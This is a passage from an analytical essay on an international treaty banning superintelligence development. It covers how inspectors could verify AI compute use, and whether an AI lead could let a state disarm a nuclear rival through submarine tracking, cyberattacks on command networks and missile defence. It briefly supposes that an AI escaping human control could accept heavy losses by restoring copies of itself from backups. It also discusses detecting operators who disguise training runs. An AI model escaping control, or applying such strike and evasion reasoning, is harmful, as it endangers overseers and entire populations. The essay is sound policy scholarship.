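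Any member could ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspicious site. This would help with MAIM's problem of false alarms. In the earlier example, intelligence services flagged 67 projects out of 1,000, of which 49 were harmless. Inspectors could visit a harmless project and clear it, with no need for a cyberattack. But the draft allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, so checking 67 projects there could take years.

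The approval rule is a worse problem. Every challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own secret laboratory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft uses as its model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it. A refusal would at least be a warning, and the draft lets both countries keep spying to check compliance. But negotiators who want reliable inspections should change this rule.

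Inspectors also have to know what the chips are doing. One simple method is to connect the chips with slow network cables. With the algorithms of 2025, training required chips to exchange data much faster than answering users' questions did. A cluster with slow enough connections could therefore run a chatbot but not train a new one.

They could also measure electricity use and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites software that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. But the operators were cooperating, and nobody had systematically tested the software on operators who disguised their work. Electricity use alone can't distinguish AI training from a large climate simulation.

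Researchers are starting to work on the problem of deception. The data for *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) include recordings of the electric current in chips that were secretly training while supposedly serving users. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that would record all the data entering and leaving a cluster, without either side being able to secretly alter the record. Inspectors need something like this because Chinese and American operators won't trust each other's recorders.

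Inspectors could then repeat some of the declared work and check that the results match. If one declared job in 100 were false and a repeat always exposed it, repeating 300 jobs chosen at random would give about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. A cheat who needed only one false job in 10,000 would have about a 3 per cent chance of being caught, so inspectors would have to check the largest jobs more often.

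### Checking on people

Cameras in registered data centres wouldn't reveal a secret laboratory, so to find one, governments would rely on intelligence agencies and on people who know about the project. The draft would forbid retaliation against whistleblowers, cancel any contract that required their silence, and offer them and their families asylum. Since members would have agreed that superintelligence could kill everyone, some employees of a secret project might be frightened enough to report it.

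Research is harder to inspect than chips. The draft relies partly on the fact that few people can do the most important work. The leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and inspectors could interview many of them and watch for groups who suddenly leave their jobs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* adds sting operations, reviews of research plans, and tests for model improvements that the developers can't explain. Such tests might reveal that a lab had used a forbidden method even if nobody saw it happen. But Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary computers could develop a new approach to AI without anyone noticing.

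### What is ready

Governments could start verifying an agreement with sales records, satellites, inspectors and cameras, but they would have to develop more convenient methods later. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many of the ideal technical tools weren't yet feasible, but that inspectors with enough physical access could often replace them. The tools would mainly let countries use more of their chips with fewer foreign inspectors on site.

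The most important missing technology is secure controls inside the chips. The draft cites an estimate that controls strong enough to resist a competent government would take two to five years to develop. Until then, if inspectors can't tell what a cluster is doing, its owner would have to switch it off and let them confirm that it stays off. That would work, but it could be extremely expensive, and a government that expected to lose much of its computing power for several years might not sign.

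Inspectors would also have to combine the methods carefully. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), for which Mauricio Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts, describes six layers of checks. Baker and colleagues warn that earlier work was unclear about how to combine such checks so that they cover one another's weak points without creating new ones. For example, a monitoring device inside a data centre might also give a foreign intelligence service a way in. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues examined several possible agreements using deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, which is sensible when the inspected country may be trying to cheat.

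### If the violator has nuclear weapons

Inspections can reveal a violation, but they can't stop a government determined to continue. Under Article XII of the draft, members should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, unless there is no time. If these fail, any member with credible evidence may take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

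The draft limits how members may use this power. A state that attacks must publicly identify its targets and explain what would make it stop. It must limit harm to civilians and may not annex territory or overthrow the government. The Executive Council reviews each attack afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues base the power on the right of self-defence, though how far that right extends is a separate legal question.

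They include no separate rule for a violator with nuclear weapons. The closest provision is a clause in which members promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation or retaliate for it. In the earlier formula for the risk of retaliation, this promise is meant to lower *a*, the chance that a state sees its vital interests under attack. But a violator would already have broken the treaty's main promise and might break this one too, and a country that never joined wouldn't have made either promise.

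Their general answer is that members can deter violations by being explicit. They say an agreement could leave military action unmentioned, as similar treaties often do, but they think clear warnings make the agreement more effective.

Yudkowsky, who didn't write the draft, discusses a nuclear-armed violator in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He imagines North Korea stealing chips and building an unmonitored data centre. He says diplomats should tell its leaders that they are terrifying the United States and China, which will destroy the data centre with conventional weapons unless it shuts down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, because it wouldn't survive the consequences, but he would have the two countries strike despite that possibility. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and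 Nate Soares likewise write that saving humanity would justify even a war, if the violator chose to escalate.

That position fits their belief that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, but a government that put the danger at 2 per cent might reasonably choose differently.

North Korea is also the easiest case, because its arsenal is small and Yudkowsky's example puts the United States and China on the same side. If China broke the treaty, the United States would have to decide whether to attack a country with about ten times as many warheads as North Korea. If the United States broke it, China would face an even more dangerous decision. The agreement would then look much like MAIM, except that each side would know where the other's declared chips were and would have had time to object.

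Scher and colleagues mention some less violent options but leave them out of the treaty. The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters that would permanently disable the chips. They could make each chip depend on a licence that both governments must keep renewing, or put important data centres in a third country that could shut them down. These measures would let a government stop a violator without firing missiles at it. But a government would be tempted to use a permanent off switch in a crisis over something else, such as Taiwan, so I think renewable licences or a neutral host country would be safer.

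An agreement can still carry less nuclear risk than a pivotal act, because members may never have to use force. Suppose members have a 2 per cent chance each year of attacking a nuclear-armed state, and that state has a 5 per cent chance of responding with nuclear weapons. The risk of nuclear retaliation is then 0.1 per cent a year, or about 3 per cent over thirty years. In the earlier example, a single attack on programs in five nuclear-armed states carried a risk of 23 per cent. All these figures are invented, and a treaty that provoked frequent confrontations could easily carry more risk than a pivotal act.

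### Secret projects, armies and breakout

The most obvious objection is that somebody will cheat. A country that hid only one in 200 of the world's frontier AI chips would have about 100,000 of them. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and one million H100 chips into China.

A country would find it harder to use smuggled chips than to hide them. If it put them all in one building, satellites could detect the power supply and cooling equipment. If it divided them among a hundred buildings, it would need to train a model across all of them, and the treaty restricts research into doing that well. More sites would also mean more employees who might talk. Old chips wear out, so the hidden stock would shrink unless the smuggling continued. These arguments are fairly persuasive for a large project in the first few years, but they become weaker as algorithms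 improve, because a cheat would need fewer chips and people.

Armed forces are another difficulty. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky wanted no exceptions for governments or militaries. The draft covers them too, but allows fewer foreign inspectors and more automated checks at sensitive sites. Armies would understandably insist on this, but a military base is the best place to hide a forbidden project. Rivals would therefore have to rely more heavily on automated checks at the sites whose operators they least trusted.

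Generals may also object to the ban itself. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk by a co-author of the draft, notes that making AI more powerful also makes it more dangerous. A country can run nuclear power stations without building bombs, but it can't so easily separate the useful part of a very capable AI from the dangerous part. The draft would let armed forces continue to use existing models. Yudkowsky and Soares add that superintelligence would kill its makers, so an army loses nothing by giving it up. That argument would persuade only leaders who believe it, because those who expect to control superintelligence would think they were giving up the best weapon ever made.

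"Breakout" means openly or secretly racing to build superintelligence before the other members can intervene. Under the draft, the world's AI chips would still exist, so a country could attempt this quickly. At the speeds the draft assumes, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a run a hundred times larger than the cap in about twelve days. Withdrawal legally takes a year, during which the country must remove or disable its large clusters, but a government that had decided to race wouldn't wait.

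Scher and colleagues reply that keeping chips in known places makes them easier to watch and disable. The council could also limit chip production to prevent stockpiling. Destroying the chips and the factories would be safer, since a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but the world would lose all the ordinary uses of AI. They admit they may not have struck the right balance. Twelve days is probably enough to switch off a cluster remotely, but leaves very little time for diplomacy and sanctions before anyone considers an airstrike.

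### A conditional treaty, or one led by middle powers

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a less drastic option, a treaty under which developers could still train models above a compute threshold, subject to strict oversight. Auditors would examine the models and the developer's security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would supervise the audits and could pause development if the risks became unacceptable.

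More countries might sign an agreement that requires a pause only when auditors find a dangerous model, because they would give up less at the start. But the auditors would need to recognise the danger in time, and Scher and colleagues say nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The order to pause would also come when a country was close to a breakthrough and had most to gain by ignoring it. A low fixed cap requires countries to give up more at the start, but it applies before anyone has a nearly finished superintelligence to defend.

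Middle powers (influential countries other than the superpowers) could also begin without waiting for the United States and China. The Netherlands has the chip-equipment maker ASML, and South Korea has two of the three companies that make high-speed memory for AI chips. With Taiwan and a few others, they could refuse to supply anyone who rejected inspections. The immediate nuclear risk would be low because they would use export controls rather than bombs.

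But their influence would take time to work, because the United States and China already have millions of chips. Both could put heavy pressure on these countries, most of which have no nuclear weapons and some of which depend on American protection. A coalition of middle powers might therefore do better to demand a treaty between the superpowers than to try to enforce a halt by itself. It could offer its own factories as the first places to inspect.

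### The lead and the authority an agreement needs

For a verified agreement to work, members have to discover a secret project before it can produce something dangerous. They also need enough economic and military power to stop a country that refuses to join. A coalition containing both superpowers would have that power against almost any country, though it still couldn't remove the risk of nuclear retaliation. The agreement doesn't require any country to have more advanced capabilities than the others. A large lead may even get in the way, since the leader has more to give up, and the draft acknowledges that the United States would lose its advantage.

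An agreement has the best claim to legitimacy of the four routes, because the countries it restrains would have consented. But that consent would be limited, since the Executive Council could amend the treaty for everyone while ordinary members could only make recommendations. Non-members would face attacks under rules they had rejected. Governments could also misuse their new powers to monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues respond that the alternative is worse, because a race could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

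They acknowledged in 2025 that governments lacked the political will for such a treaty. MIRI's *Summary* suggests starting with a joint promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure, followed by secure communication channels, advance notice of large training runs, and joint tests of verification methods. Each step would be useful even if the next never came, but moving slowly would make verification harder. If algorithms keep improving threefold each year, inspectors who start two years late will have to look for clusters a ninth of the size.

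## Could an AI lead cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent?

Unlike a treaty, a plan to stop nuclear-armed rivals without their consent needs a large lead in AI. The size of the lead needed depends on how far AI could reduce *s* from the earlier formula, the chance that enough of a rival's nuclear forces survive to retaliate.

People who discuss AI dominance often confuse two kinds of lead. Subnuclear dominance means that a state can beat its rival at everything short of nuclear war. It has the richer economy, the stronger conventional forces and the better hackers, but the rival can still destroy its cities. A strategic monopoly means that the rival can no longer destroy the leader's cities, because the leader could destroy, paralyse or block the rival's nuclear forces. A state with such a monopoly over every rival would have a decisive strategic advantage.

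Dominance short of nuclear weapons already exists, and it achieves less than one might expect. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, are the best-known sceptics about AI-enabled disarming strikes. In *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), they point out that the US economy is almost 15 times the size of Russia's and almost 1,000 times North Korea's, yet the US struggles to get its way with either. In their interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy explained that the outcome of a dispute between nuclear powers depends less on which side is stronger than on which cares more and will run a higher risk of war.

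An online essay, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, describes how an AI leader might still get much of what it wants from a rival without disabling the rival's missiles. It could demand one concession at a time, each too small to justify nuclear war, while using AI-written propaganda to persuade the rival's elite that resistance was hopeless. But nobody can predict which demand would provoke a nuclear response. The method is also far too slow to shut down every dangerous AI project at once, so doing that by force would require something close to a strategic monopoly.

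### Counterforce before AI

The hope of disarming a nuclear power is much older than modern AI. The blogger Govind Pimpale notes that the United States briefly had the ability to disarm the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and that many Americans thought they were close to regaining it in the 1980s. A secret government study in 1983 found that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. The US Navy was also good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Winter-Levy thinks this advantage was real but never large enough for a disarming strike.

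The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press revived the question in *The End of MAD?* (2006), which modelled a surprise American attack on Russia. By pimpale's account, they counted 799 targets and calculated that the United States would need 2,890 warheads to destroy them. They doubted that Russian leaders could decide to retaliate in time, partly because Russia's defences had decayed since the Soviet collapse. The United States now has about 1,770 deployed warheads, so by that estimate it would first have to load more than 1,100 more without anyone noticing. More accurate missiles would reduce the number of warheads needed.

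Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* extends this thinking to superintelligence. He compares a lead of a few years to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991, and expects better sensors, swarms of tiny drones and improved missile defence to overcome even a nuclear deterrent. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War doesn't show that such an advantage can overcome a nuclear deterrent.

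Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes a more detailed case that doesn't depend on superintelligence. He argues that the obstacles to a disarming strike have mostly been financial. If AI did most of the design and management work, the leading country might be able to afford satellites, drones and interceptors by the mid-2030s on a scale no country can afford today. He thinks only the United States and China could try this.

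### Finding the submarines and launchers

A disarming strike would have to destroy silos, bombers, mobile launchers and submarines at almost the same time. Silos and airfields don't move, so the AI leader's main difficulty would be finding the mobile launchers and submarines.

Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, and sound travels through it in complicated ways. Modern missile submarines are so quiet that a British and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009. AI could help find them by combining faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that might detect a submarine's wake. Pimpale imagines large constellations of radar and laser satellites to locate submarines, and underwater drones to follow them.

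The satellites' radar detects wakes only in certain conditions, and their lasers need clear weather and can't reach a submarine that dives deep enough. Today's underwater drones can't operate for long or easily communicate without being detected. False alarms would also be a serious problem. A network that searched a million patches of ocean and wrongly reported a submarine in one of every 10,000 would raise about 100 false alarms.

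The rival could add to the confusion by playing recorded submarine noise underwater, or it could keep its real submarines in defended waters near home, as Russia and China generally do. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

Finding mobile launchers looks like an easier problem for AI. They are large trucks that carry missiles, and China parades them through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures for software to learn from. American satellites and aircraft already collect more data than human analysts can read. But a rival can respond cheaply, by hanging nets over roads, building dummy trucks or driving faster. A launcher that doubles its speed can be anywhere in an area up to four times as large by the time a missile arrives.

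The success of a strike depends heavily on the rival's state of alert. pimpale notes that Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, where an attacker can easily hit them, and that most countries have only some of their missile submarines at sea. He therefore thinks a strike would be most feasible in peacetime, without warning. If the company in the first example wrecked a government's AI chips and left the missiles for later, it would lose the advantage of surprise, because the government would have every reason to send its launchers and submarines out of reach.

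Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, doubts that better computers can solve the search problem at all. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted that it would become possible in the first quarter of the 21st century to find and target anything moving on the earth's surface. That period has passed, and armies can still hide things. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin 2025), a review of Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, describes two reasons Geist gives for such failures.

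One problem is that data can be wrong, and an analyst can't tell from the data alone which parts to ignore. The other comes from computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. If sensors report 100 objects that could each be a launcher or a decoy, there are about 10³⁰ possible combinations. More data would rule some of them out, but the computer also has to reconcile each new piece with the rest, and that work can grow faster than computing power does.

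Lin, a senior research scholar at Stanford, likes the book but notes that the mathematical result concerns the worst possible case, and that real battlefields may be easier. Lin adds that computers can often find a nearly correct answer with far less work than a perfect one. Both points are fair, but they apply more to an ordinary commander than to someone planning a disarming strike, because the rival will make the problem as hard as it can and a nearly correct answer may miss a submarine.

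AI may also be better at hiding weapons than at finding them. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, suggest that armies could build "fog of war machines", AI systems that plan decoys and false signals to confuse an enemy's sensors. The hiding side knows where its forces are and can test its tricks against its own launchers, while the other side has to guess what the tricks will be.

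Geist's argument is strongest against the idea that more intelligence will automatically reveal everything, but it is weaker if a state with an AI lead can watch a careless rival for years. The Soviet Union was slow to notice how well the Americans could track its submarines, and a future government could be just as slow.

### Why 99 per cent isn't enough

The arithmetic is the same as for the company's attack on seventy sites. If an attacker has an independent chance *p* of destroying each of *n* launchers, the chance that at least one survives is

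1 − *p*ⁿ.

The table shows what happens with 100 launchers.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that at least one survives |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 10 | Almost certain |
| 0.99 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.9999 | 0.01 | 1% |

An attacker that wants a 99 per cent chance of destroying them all therefore needs about a 99.99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If it had to disarm two such countries on the same day, a 99 per cent chance against each would still leave about a 2 per cent chance that something survived. Alliances make this a practical problem, because China couldn't disarm the United States without also worrying about British and French submarines.

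How reliable the attack must be also depends on how much the attacker is willing to lose. Many academics think a nuclear war is unwinnable unless a first strike destroys nearly all of the enemy's weapons, because even a tenth of Russia's or China's would devastate the United States. But American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. With a 0.99 chance of destroying each launcher, there is about a 0.05 per cent chance that more than five survive. A government prepared to face five surviving launchers, each of which might carry several warheads, could act with a much smaller lead than one that would accept none.

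A reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* pointed out that an AI that had escaped human control might accept far greater losses than an elected president would, since it could restore destroyed copies of itself from backups. It might therefore attack with a smaller lead.

### Cutting off the orders to launch

The state leading in AI could try to stop launch orders from reaching its rival's weapons instead of destroying them all. Nuclear command, control and communications systems detect attacks, inform leaders and carry their orders to the forces. The American system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and underground command centres.

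AI could help most with hacking, because the work is almost entirely done on computers. Much of the software is old and probably contains flaws. Pimpale cites Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding such flaws, as evidence that an attacker might confuse or delay a warning system, though he doubts that a complete takeover is possible. The weaknesses in internet cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 are another reason not to assume that well-established protections will hold.

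Nuclear command networks are among the best-protected systems any government has. Many are disconnected from the internet, and they use several kinds of equipment, some of it not digital. An intruder who stays inside one for months may get caught, and the victim could easily mistake the intrusion for the start of a nuclear attack. Hacking also can't destroy a bunker under 700 metres of rock. Even pimpale, who thinks an attacker could delay orders to submarines, doubts that it could reliably cut off missile silos if the defender had buried enough cables.

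Some countries have also planned for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the captain would open if he or she concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. Russia has a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Winter-Levy says it is designed to retaliate automatically, while pimpale believes it only passes the decision to officers in a bunker. Either way, killing the leaders might not prevent retaliation, and it would remove the people best placed to surrender.

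A successful attack on command would still change the arithmetic, because it would affect many launchers at once. The survival table assumes that each launcher's fate is independent. Let *c* be the chance that the attack silences all of them for long enough to destroy them. The chance that at least one can retaliate is then

(1 − *c*)(1 − *p*ⁿ).

With 100 launchers and *p* at 0.99, the risk is 63 per cent if *c* is zero, 32 per cent if *c* is 50 per cent, and 6 per cent if *c* is 90 per cent. To cut the risk to 1 per cent, *c* would have to be about 98.4 per cent. That would be very hard for a cyberattack on a secret network to achieve, but it may be more attainable than a 0.9999 chance of hitting each launcher.

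A single failure that affects many parts of the attack at once can also preserve the rival's deterrent. A new type of decoy might fool the leader's whole tracking system, or a routine software update might close the vulnerability its hackers planned to use. If there is a 5 per cent chance that such a failure leaves part of the arsenal intact, the risk of retaliation is at least 5 per cent, however accurate the individual missiles are.

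### Shooting down the missiles that remain

Missile defence would let the leader tolerate an imperfect first strike. Suppose the strike destroys each of 100 launchers with a probability of 0.99, each surviving launcher fires one warhead, and the defence stops nine out of ten warheads. The defence would then cut the chance of any warhead landing from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent. pimpale thinks missile defence is what makes the scheme viable.

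Submarines undermine this calculation because one can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. If a single submarine escaped and fired them all, a defence with a 99 per cent chance of stopping each warhead would still have about an 87 per cent chance of letting at least one through.

Current defences are nowhere near that good. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, and Pimpale puts the accuracy of each at 55 per cent. If it fired four at every warhead, it would have about a 96 per cent chance of stopping each one, but would run out of interceptors after eleven warheads. AI could help interceptors tell warheads from decoys and predict their paths. But it would have to learn from data about foreign missiles, and other countries can hide that data or stage misleading tests.

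Pimpale proposes building vastly more interceptors, including about 100,000 in space that could hit missiles soon after launch, before they release their warheads and decoys. But satellites move, so most would be over the wrong part of the world at any given time. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 space interceptors to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile. At that rate, 100,000 interceptors could stop about 60 such missiles launched together from one area. China's new silo fields alone may hold more than 100 missiles, and faster missiles would be harder to stop. Pimpale's interceptors might therefore be enough only if a first strike had already destroyed most of the arsenal.

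His argument that the leader could afford all this depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of countering it. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the side building missiles can easily bankrupt the side building interceptors. If AI reduced the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the side building interceptors would have the advantage.

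That example requires interceptors to become 100 times cheaper, while Pimpale's article predicts that AI will cut military costs by about a factor of ten. A tenfold cut would make an interceptor cost the same as a missile, and a defender that fired four at each would still spend four times as much. (His longer essay speaks of "orders of magnitude", which would be enough.)

Even a tenfold cut may be optimistic. Pimpale found that two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, spent between 31 and 51 per cent of their money on producing and delivering what they sold, and the rest on research, development and administration. If AI made the rest free, total costs would still be roughly a third to a half of their present level. For a tenfold saving, AI would also have to cut production costs by 68 to 80 per cent.

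Pimpale partly answers this by arguing that office work accounts for most of the cost of many expensive parts. A device that tells a satellite which way it is facing can cost over $100,000, although its materials may cost only a few thousand. He expects larger savings on military equipment, which involves extra paperwork and security rules. A big cost reduction is therefore plausible, but it depends on AI transforming the suppliers as well as the design offices.

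The rival could also spend money on more missiles or decoys, or on weapons that avoid missile defences altogether. Russia is already developing one such weapon, Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. Winter-Levy and Lalwani add that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into enemy territory in advance.

### A plan nobody can rehearse

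Before attacking, the leader would need good reason to trust its estimate of the chance of success. To be 95 per cent confident that a method works at least 9,999 times out of 10,000, it would need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. It could test individual missiles and use satellites to track real submarines in peacetime. But it couldn't practise destroying the rival's whole arsenal, or test its malware on the real command network, without risking war.

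Simulations would help only if they were accurate, and the rival would have hidden the most important facts. The AI's own confidence wouldn't resolve that uncertainty. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Even a president who believed it might not risk dozens of cities by acting on the claim.

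Supporters of the idea can reply that governments have often started wars on much weaker evidence. Pimpale also thinks more accurate missiles would make leaders less reluctant to strike. Lieber and Press argued in 2017 that missiles had become precise enough to destroy silos with much smaller warheads. Pimpale estimates that this could reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands, which he regards as within the range of wars that countries are willing to start. But smaller warheads wouldn't reduce deaths in the attacking country if the strike failed, and the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union even when it alone had nuclear weapons.

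### How much time the rival has

Much of the disagreement comes down to timing. Winter-Levy thinks the critical question is whether AI gives one country an advantage faster than others can adapt to it. Let *B* be the time the leader takes to build what it needs, *H* the time for which it can hide the work, and *A* the time its rival takes to respond after finding out. The rival is vulnerable for

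*H* + *A* − *B*,

and if the answer is negative, the rival is ready before the leader is.

Suppose the leader needs four years to launch its satellites and interceptors and can disguise their purpose for the first year. A rival that needs two years to respond would be ready a year before the leader finishes. If the advantage instead comes from software that takes a year to write and stays secret for that year, the same rival is vulnerable for two years.

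Winter-Levy and Lalwani mostly have the slower case in mind. Missile defences take years to build, and other countries can watch their construction. Armies also absorb new technology slowly, particularly when a mistake could start a nuclear war. Many countermeasures, such as hanging nets over roads, are simple enough for a country without advanced AI.

Pimpale accepts that countermeasures exist but thinks the leader can keep finding ways around them. He estimates that the leader would need two to five years to break out once its AI lead was large enough. A public project might lead the rival to give in without a fight, but it would also give the rival time to prepare. Secrecy would reduce that time, but one successful spy could ruin the project. His mid-2030s date assumes that AI keeps improving at roughly its recent pace. If AI research becomes fully automated, the advantage could come sooner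 and grow much faster. Winter-Levy and Lalwani concede that such a jump could threaten deterrence in ways nobody can foresee.

The answer also depends on the rival. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the United States probably couldn't cancel China's deterrent, although China has far fewer warheads than Russia, because China has its own AI industry and could keep improving its defences. Russia's arsenal would protect it for a while, but without competitive AI it might gradually fall so far behind that nuclear weapons were its only source of influence. Smaller nuclear powers would be easier to disarm. On this view, a nuclear arsenal gives a country time, and how much that time helps depends on whether the country can develop or obtain advanced AI.

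This makes a strategic monopoly over China the hardest to get, and the plan to stop every dangerous AI project has to cover China. The sceptics seem right about a lead of a few months, or even a year or two at the current pace, because the leader would have to build too much where rivals could see it. They have much less reason for confidence if automated research turns that lead into decades of technical progress. Fear of losing a deterrent could also do harm before anyone knew whether the sceptics were right. Horowitz (2026) suggests that states less confident in their second strike are more likely to use AI in ways that speed up escalation.

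The scale of construction matters most for a company acting alone. A government might be able to launch thousands of satellites and deploy many interceptors, but a company trying to disable its rivals over a weekend couldn't do that in secret. It would have to rely on software to find the missiles and stop their crews from launching them, and it would have no defence against any it missed.

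## Would a nuclear-armed state fight to stop an AI program?

A government whose missiles would survive an attack might still choose not to use them over AI. It could strike first to stop a rival's AI program before it succeeds, but that would start a war over a danger that might never arrive. It could also retaliate after someone had disabled its own program, but that would not replace the chips it had lost.

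Anyone planning a pivotal act has to worry that the victim might retaliate afterwards and that a rival that learned of the plan might attack beforehand. In the earlier formula for the risk of retaliation, *r* = *a* × *s* × *u*, better weapons and sensors mostly affect *s*, the chance that enough of the victim's forces survive. The other two terms depend on what the victim's leaders fear and what they would risk.

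### Fighting now for fear of later

The political scientist Robert Powell gave the standard account of preventive war in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). A declining state may fight today because a rising state can't credibly promise to hold back once it is stronger. This can happen even when both governments understand the situation perfectly.

Suppose two states share something worth 100, of which 10 comes in the next few years and 90 comes after the balance of power shifts. If the declining state fights now, it has a 60 per cent chance of winning everything and the war costs it 10, so fighting is worth 50. After the shift, its chance of winning falls to 20 per cent. A war for the remaining 90, again costing 10, would be worth 8, and the rising state would never have to offer more than that. Even if the declining state received the whole 10 in the meantime, waiting would bring it 18.

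A deal could leave both sides better off than a war. If the rising state gave up the 10 now and 45 later, the declining state would get 55, and the rising state would keep 45 instead of the 30 it could expect from fighting. But once the rising state was stronger, it could hand over only 8 of the promised 45, and the declining state fights because it can foresee this.

AI could produce an unusually large shift of this kind. Delaney discusses whether American superintelligence would leave China almost powerless, by which he means that the Communist Party would lose control of the country or that China would stop being a great power. No American president can guarantee that later presidents won't seek either outcome.

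Nuclear weapons make fighting much less attractive. In the example, the declining state would do better to wait if its average losses from a war exceeded 50. A 4 per cent chance of a nuclear response that would inflict losses of 1,000 is enough to raise that average from 10 to 50. This risk is the main reason to doubt that the United States or China would attack the other's AI program, but nuclear weapons also affect how much each has to fear from the other's success.

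### When a working deterrent is about to fail

Suppose China is behind the United States in AI. If China's nuclear weapons will still work after the Americans build much better AI, American leaders can't conquer China without risking their own cities. China might lose markets and influence, but it has less reason to start a war. If American AI will make those weapons useless, China has good reason to be afraid, but it couldn't deter anyone with them once that happened.

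People who warn of nuclear war over AI sometimes assume both that a rival's lead threatens a state's survival and that the state can destroy the rival. These assumptions fit together best if the state's nuclear arsenal works today but the state expects it to fail later.

The formula can show how much the timing matters. Let *s*′ be the chance that the state's forces could survive an attack a few years from now, as its leaders see it. Suppose, very roughly, that the chance of their treating the loss of their AI as an attack on vital interests is 1 − *s*′. The risk of retaliation is then

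r = (1 − *s*′) × *s* × *u*.

The table sets *u*, the chance that leaders use the forces they have left, at 20 per cent. All the figures are invented.

| Deterrent works today (*s*) | Leaders expect it to work later (*s*′) | Risk of nuclear retaliation |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 95% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% | 2% |
| 95% | 10% | 17% |

If leaders expect no change, the risk can't exceed 5 per cent, however good or bad the arsenal is. The risk more than triples when a reliable deterrent seems about to fail.

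A pivotal act could create that expectation. It would leave the victim's missiles intact but destroy the AI the victim needed to hide them and secure its command network, while the attacker kept its own AI. Leaders who had been fairly calm about the long term might conclude that their weapons would remain effective for only a year or two.

A secure arsenal protects a state from the worst outcomes but still leaves it some motive to fight, because an AI leader could extract concessions too small to justify nuclear war. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat AI-enabled attempts to disarm a nuclear power, even by a superintelligence. If Chinese and American leaders agreed with him, they would have much less reason for preventive war.

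States may not agree, though, and their beliefs matter more than the facts. Rendall and colleagues note that fear of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis even if the fear were unjustified.

### RAND's conditions for a preventive attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025), is the most direct study of whether states would fight over AGI. Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

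They consider four things:

- how large, fast and lasting the expected shift in power is;
- whether an attack would work;
- what it would cost;
- whether leaders already think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

The risk of war is highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they think the change will be rapid and the first country to build AGI will stay ahead. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a lagging state has time to catch up and less reason to risk war.

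In his newsletter *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) quotes the later RAND version on when leaders might "roll the iron dice". They would have to believe that a rival's AGI would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction. They would also have to believe that they could stop it by force without starting a general war that might destroy them anyway. The second belief is hard to hold against a rival with hundreds of warheads.

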